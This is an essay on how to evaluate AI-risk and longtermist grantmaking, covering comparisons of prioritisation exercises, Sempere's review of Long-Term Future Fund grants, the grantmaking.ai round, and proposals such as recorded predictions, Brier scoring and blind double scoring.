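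A label like "starkly neglected" is easier to check if it comes with a number and a date, such as "a few dozen full-time people in 2025", because the next funder then knows what to count again. The funder should also note which pending decisions could change whether the risk is neglected. In November 2026 these included the awards from the joint call on interacting agents and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's animal welfare round. Longview's two 2026 calls had closed months earlier, so anyone planning a large grant in either field could ask Longview how many good applications it could not fund.

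## How well have prioritisation exercises worked?

A prioritisation exercise succeeds if it finds something others had missed, the finding changes a decision, and the new decision does more good than the old one would have. A funder who discovers an overlooked risk but makes the same grants as before has gained nothing yet, and a funder who does change their grants may still move the money somewhere worse.

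Publications and grant records show what people were working on at the time, so it is fairly easy to check whether others had missed something. It is harder to tell whether a decision changed, unless the funder wrote down its plans beforehand. Outsiders could not tell, for example, whether the AI Worldviews Contest changed any of Open Philanthropy's grants.

A prioritisation exercise can be worth its cost even if it improves decisions only slightly. One that costs $200,000 and redirects $5 million pays for itself if the redirected money does 4% more good than it would have done elsewhere. But nobody could detect an improvement that small in work to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

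### Why quiet years prove little

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and a funder wants to know whether its project cut that to 0.9%. Ten years would pass without a catastrophe 91.4% of the time if the project worked, and 90.4% of the time if it didn't. A funder who started out 50% confident in the project would be 50.3% confident after ten years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe during those years would lower the funder's confidence only from 50% to about 47%.

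Evaluators have to look at nearer-term results instead, such as whether a legislature passed a bill, but these can also be hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a follow-up of grants made through the blog, includes a grant for voting reform in Seattle. The reform failed, but a rival proposal that its opponents had put forward to sabotage it unexpectedly passed, giving Seattle a new voting method that may not be a good one. The blog suggests checking how close the city's November 2027 general elections are, and leaves open whether the grant was a success. The results of AI policy grants can be just as hard to interpret, and often there is no election to check them against.

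### Do separate exercises agree?

Even if nobody can observe whether a priority was right, a funder can still check whether different exercises chose the same priorities. The table compares four exercises. Dickens and Coefficient Giving did not rank the items on their lists.

| Exercise | Question | Who answered | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS survey | Which technical research would reduce severe harm, and would $10 million over two years bring progress? | 53 researchers | Forecasting the abilities of larger models; testing for weapons, deception and cyberattack skills; monitoring AI agents |
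| MIT study | Which risks could do the most severe harm by 2030? | 272 experts | Dangerous capabilities; competitive dynamics; weapons and cyberattacks; power centralisation; false information |
| Dickens report | Which projects deserve more attention? | One researcher | Talking to policymakers about existential risk; writing legislation on it; training AI to be more animal-friendly; plans for animal welfare after transformative AI |
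| Coefficient Giving's list | Which projects lack good applicants? | The head of its AI governance team | Router software; crisis de-escalation; treaty verification; incident reporting; tools for detecting dangerous behaviour |

No item appears on all four lists, mostly because the questions differed. MIT's expert panel ranked harms, while the other three exercises looked for useful work, so a risk on one list may match a project on another. MIT's panel put weapons and cyberattacks near the top, and IAPS's respondents wanted tests of whether models can help with either. Coefficient's list includes treaty verification and crisis de-escalation, which would both help with the competition between countries that worried MIT's panel.

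Other differences come from what each exercise left out. The IAPS survey did not cover policy, and Dickens set technical research aside, so their lists could hardly have overlapped. Power centralisation appears only on MIT's list, but that doesn't mean the others judged it unimportant. IAPS ranked technical research, Dickens left out AI-enabled coups because he saw no way to solve the problem in time, and Coefficient's list is only a set of examples.

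Animals appear only on Dickens's list, and MIT's 24 risks have no separate category for farmed animals. Dickens assumes that animal welfare matters. He argues that, even if AI does what humans want, there may be a 20% chance that things go badly for animals, while work on the problem gets much less than 20% of the funding that AI safety does. Comparing a probability with a funding ratio only works if the two problems are about equally important and tractable. Dickens thinks animal welfare is probably less important than existential risk, so his argument needs a larger funding gap than he suggests.

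It is hard to tell how much the results depend on who took part, because no two of these exercises used the same question with different groups. The choice of question can matter a lot even within one panel. In the MIT study, overreliance on AI ranked much higher among the experts' main concerns than it did for severity. The individual probably matters most in Dickens's report, since he has no background in policy and says he spent an hour on some topics that could fill a doctoral dissertation.

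Agreement between exercises is good evidence only if they are independent. Suppose one of ten areas is the best, and each of two evaluators has a 40% chance of picking it and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If they independently choose the same area, there is an 80% chance that it is the best, compared with 40% if the second evaluator copied the first. IAPS's respondents and MIT's panel both stressed dangerous capabilities, but the two groups are probably not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent respondents would be.

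### Sempere's review of past grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) looks at what came of two rounds of small, mostly speculative grants from November 2018 and April 2019. The grantees had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, and rated the results against what one might have expected from the grant.

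| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with little information also succeeded, the figure would be 74%. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grantees, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find. Even with complete information, 23 grants would be too few to measure the fund's judgement precisely. A fund with a true success rate anywhere from about 29% to 67% could easily have had 11 successes out of 23.

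The ratings also depend on how much each grant was expected to achieve, which Sempere had to judge afterwards. His example is a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. According to its organiser, the grant kept the centre going until it could support itself. Sempere rated this "as successful as expected", although the case for the centre's impact looked much the same as it had three years earlier and it was still unclear how much good the centre did.

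A $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, comes closer to meeting all three conditions for success. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Even if he had received $39,000 in each of those years, that would be less than ten cents a view. Other funders had also missed the opportunity, according to *Our grantmaking process* by the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, a later spin-off. It says the fund's team was the first to fund the videos, at a time when other funders were sceptical of technical communication outside academic papers.

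However, Miles already had an audience and was earning about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so he might have made many of the videos anyway. Sempere thinks the grant was good value even if it gets only part of the credit, but notes that its importance depends on whether viewers become researchers or donors, or whether the videos change society more broadly, which nobody had measured.

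Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, somewhat lower than in his table, and finds it intuitively disappointing. He adds that it may show the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The success rate isn't enough to judge this, because under hits-based giving a few very large successes matter more than the number of failures.

He also found that grantees did significantly better when they had already done the kind of work they were seeking funding for. A funder could raise its success rate by favouring such people, but nobody may have experience in the most neglected work.

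The size of the fund's budget also affected which projects received grants. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) announcement, applications had been open for about a month when an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived. The managers reopened applications for two weeks and gave $875,150 to 21 grantees. Without the donation, the fund might not have had most of that money, so some of the grants Sempere reviewed may have gone to projects that would otherwise have ranked too low to fund.

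### The fund's closure

EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, its outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy, and did not give poor results as the reason. Of the fund's last $3.7 million or so, about $2.8 million is going to existing applicants and longtermist projects, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

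The fund's last narrative report covers grants from May 2023 to March 2024, so evaluators have only short database entries for later grants. The fund's successor has promised its first quarterly report by the end of 2026. Sempere's review is also a poor guide to the fund's later years. Commenters pointed out in 2021 that the fund had already changed a lot since 2018.

### The grantmaking.ai round

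A newer experiment, the grantmaking.ai round described earlier, was meant to find small projects that larger funders miss. It divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* names three reviewers, Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, and sets 28 July 2026 as the target date for decisions. After the first screening, 438 applications remained, or 146 per reviewer if split evenly.

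The round showed that a small team could attract hundreds of applications and distribute the money within weeks. It is too early to know whether the grants did any good. The organisers published a retrospective on 14 August 2026, weeks after the round closed, when the projects had barely begun. They wrote that they had "many ideas for the future" but needed time to settle their plans. They had hoped to give out about $1 million a month if the first round went well, but the bulletin had found no announcement of a second round by 1 November. The organisers may have been disappointed with the results, or may just have lacked money or staff.

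A low acceptance rate doesn't show that the reviewers chose well either. Astral Codex Ten's programme, which is not limited to AI, accepted a similar share, 42 of 654 applications. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), many of the rejected ideas were great. The programme turned some down because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, had complicated conflicts of interest or didn't have enough money.

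### One large funder

Coefficient Giving directs about half or more of the field's philanthropic money, so critics worry that whatever it overlooks will go unfunded. One reply is that the number of funders is growing and their interests differ.

Having more funders doesn't always add independent opinions. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 small grants a year. BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 by November 2026, nearly all of them in 2026, averaging about $7,000. Coefficient is a large donor to BlueDot, and in September it handed BlueDot its career-transition programme, with a grant to support it. BlueDot makes its own decisions, but if both funders reject an applicant, their judgements may not be independent.

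Smaller funders may also defer to Coefficient because it has more staff and sees more applications. That is often reasonable, but if everyone defers, the field ends up with one opinion. Dickens handled a similar problem more openly. Some people he respects believe advocacy about AI risk backfires by default. He writes that he doesn't understand why they believe this and may be missing something important, but he recommends advocacy anyway.

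His evidence is an earlier review in which he found that peaceful protests increased public support. He infers that milder kinds of advocacy are unlikely to backfire, but admits he has no direct evidence for this. The inference is weak, since a badly handled briefing can make a legislator stop trusting an organisation without affecting public opinion. But he stated the disagreement, so others can ask the sceptics for their reasons.

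### A shared social circle

The same people also evaluate grants for several funders. Oliver Habryka helped lead the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019, helped develop the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, and then launched Lightcone Commons, where he is an evaluator. Zvi has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, and he and the head of the Transformative AI Fund both evaluate for Lightcone Commons. Abramovitch reviewed applications for grantmaking.ai and leads the Falcon Fund. JueYan Zhang runs AISTOF and sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences.

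New applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund may have trouble getting past the about 40 people who can approve its faster Speculation Grants. Winning one of these grants guarantees an applicant a place in the next main round. According to the bulletin, the fund says more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. So the main evaluators see few projects that none of those 40 people has backed.

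Conflicts of interest can affect outside reviews too. Sempere left five grants out of his review because of perceived conflicts. These grants were worth $195,000, about a fifth of the money in the two rounds.

MIT's panel, which included risk managers from financial services, shows that researchers can find qualified people outside the field. The usual defence of relying on insiders is that the field is small and that people who understand the work tend to know one another. Insiders do disagree, and commenters scathingly criticised some of the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants. But people who argue about individual grants may still share an assumption that none of them thinks to question.

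### Unpublished failures and foregone conclusions

Failures often stay private. Sempere shared his grant-by-grant assessments with some of the fund's managers, and some found them at least somewhat useful. He did not publish them because he thought a bad public review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, especially since some of his assessments might be wrong. These are good reasons to protect an individual with a $20,000 grant, but they are much weaker for an organisation that received millions, and they don't apply to totals like those in his table. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had done such a review.

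If funders publish only their successes, others will repeat their mistakes. Suppose five funders, one after another, each spend $300,000 on the same unpromising approach because they don't hear about the earlier failures. A short anonymous report after the first failure could have saved the other four up to $1.2 million in total.

Exercises may also justify choices already made. Dickens writes that he could have investigated alignment research, but doubts that he would have recommended any of it. Leaving it out saved time, and he is open about his assumptions, so readers who reject them can discount his conclusions. A conclusion chosen in advance can still be right, but an exercise that could only have given one answer is little evidence for that answer. A funder can guard against this by writing down, before the work begins, which grants it would make without the exercise and what findings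 would change them.

### Recorded predictions

Before making each grant, grantmakers could write down the probability that it will achieve a specific result by a specific date. For a group that drafts legislation, the result might be that a lawmaker introduces its text within 18 months. Dickens's remark that Congress had a good chance of being friendlier to regulation after the 2026 elections would need a probability and a definition of "friendlier" before anyone could score it.

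The Brier score is a common way to score such predictions. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose five of ten grants succeed. A grantmaker who gave all ten a 50% chance scores 0.25. Another, who gave an 80% chance to five grants, four of which succeeded, and a 20% chance to the other five, one of which succeeded, scores 0.16. Both were well calibrated, but only the second could tell the better grants from the worse ones, as funders need to do.

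Grantmakers might choose easy targets to protect their scores. To prevent this, someone else could set the targets, and the funder could judge grantmakers on both their accuracy and the total good they expect to do. A prediction about a bill also doesn't measure whether the law reduces the risk.

### Blind double scoring

Two evaluators could score the same applications without seeing each other's scores. grantmaking.ai considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another, but decided against it for its first round. Having a second evaluator score a random 100 of the 581 applications would take only about 33 hours, at 20 minutes each.

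The results would help funders correct for the optimizer's curse. If the two evaluators' errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their scores is an estimate of k, the factor for shrinking estimates towards the average. Funders could then calculate k from their own evaluators' scores instead of guessing it.

If the evaluators share a bias, their scores will agree more and k will look too high, so one of them should come from outside the usual circle. Hiding applicants' names could reduce favouritism, but Sempere found that a team's record matters, so evaluators could score the plan before seeing who wrote it.

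### Following up on rejected applications

Reviews of funded projects alone can't show what the money achieved, because some projects would have succeeded without it. The grantmaking.ai round offers a useful comparison group, since reviewers endorsed at least 58 projects that received no money from it. Suppose half of the 33 funded projects and 40% of those 58 succeed. If the groups were otherwise alike, the grants would have raised the success rate by only ten percentage points, and most of the funded projects that succeeded would have done so anyway.

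Most of the information in the applications is public, so an outsider could attempt this without the organisers' help. One round would not be enough, because with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about a third of the time. It would take roughly five such rounds to distinguish the gap from chance.

Funded and rejected projects probably aren't alike, since reviewers presumably funded the ones they liked best. A funder could make the comparison fairer by choosing at random among projects it considers equally good. Projects that Astral Codex Ten rejected because of conflicts of interest or lack of money would also be informative, since their ideas were not the problem. Comparing projects from different years is less reliable. Zvi struggled to find worthy applications in 2021 but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, so a project rejected in 2025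 might have been funded in 2021.

Another funder may have paid for a project that the first one rejected. Lightcone Commons, for example, imports applications from grantmaking.ai. An evaluator should record any such funding, because it suggests that the first funder's money would have made less difference.

Following up on applications tests how well a funder chooses among projects, but not how well it ranks risks. To test its ranking, a funder could reserve a small part of its budget for areas just below its cut-off and choose among them at random. For a funder with $10 million a year, 5% of the budget would pay for two grants of $250,000. The funder could then check whether those areas produced worse results than the ones it ranked higher, or whether it had ranked them low only because it had never looked at them closely.
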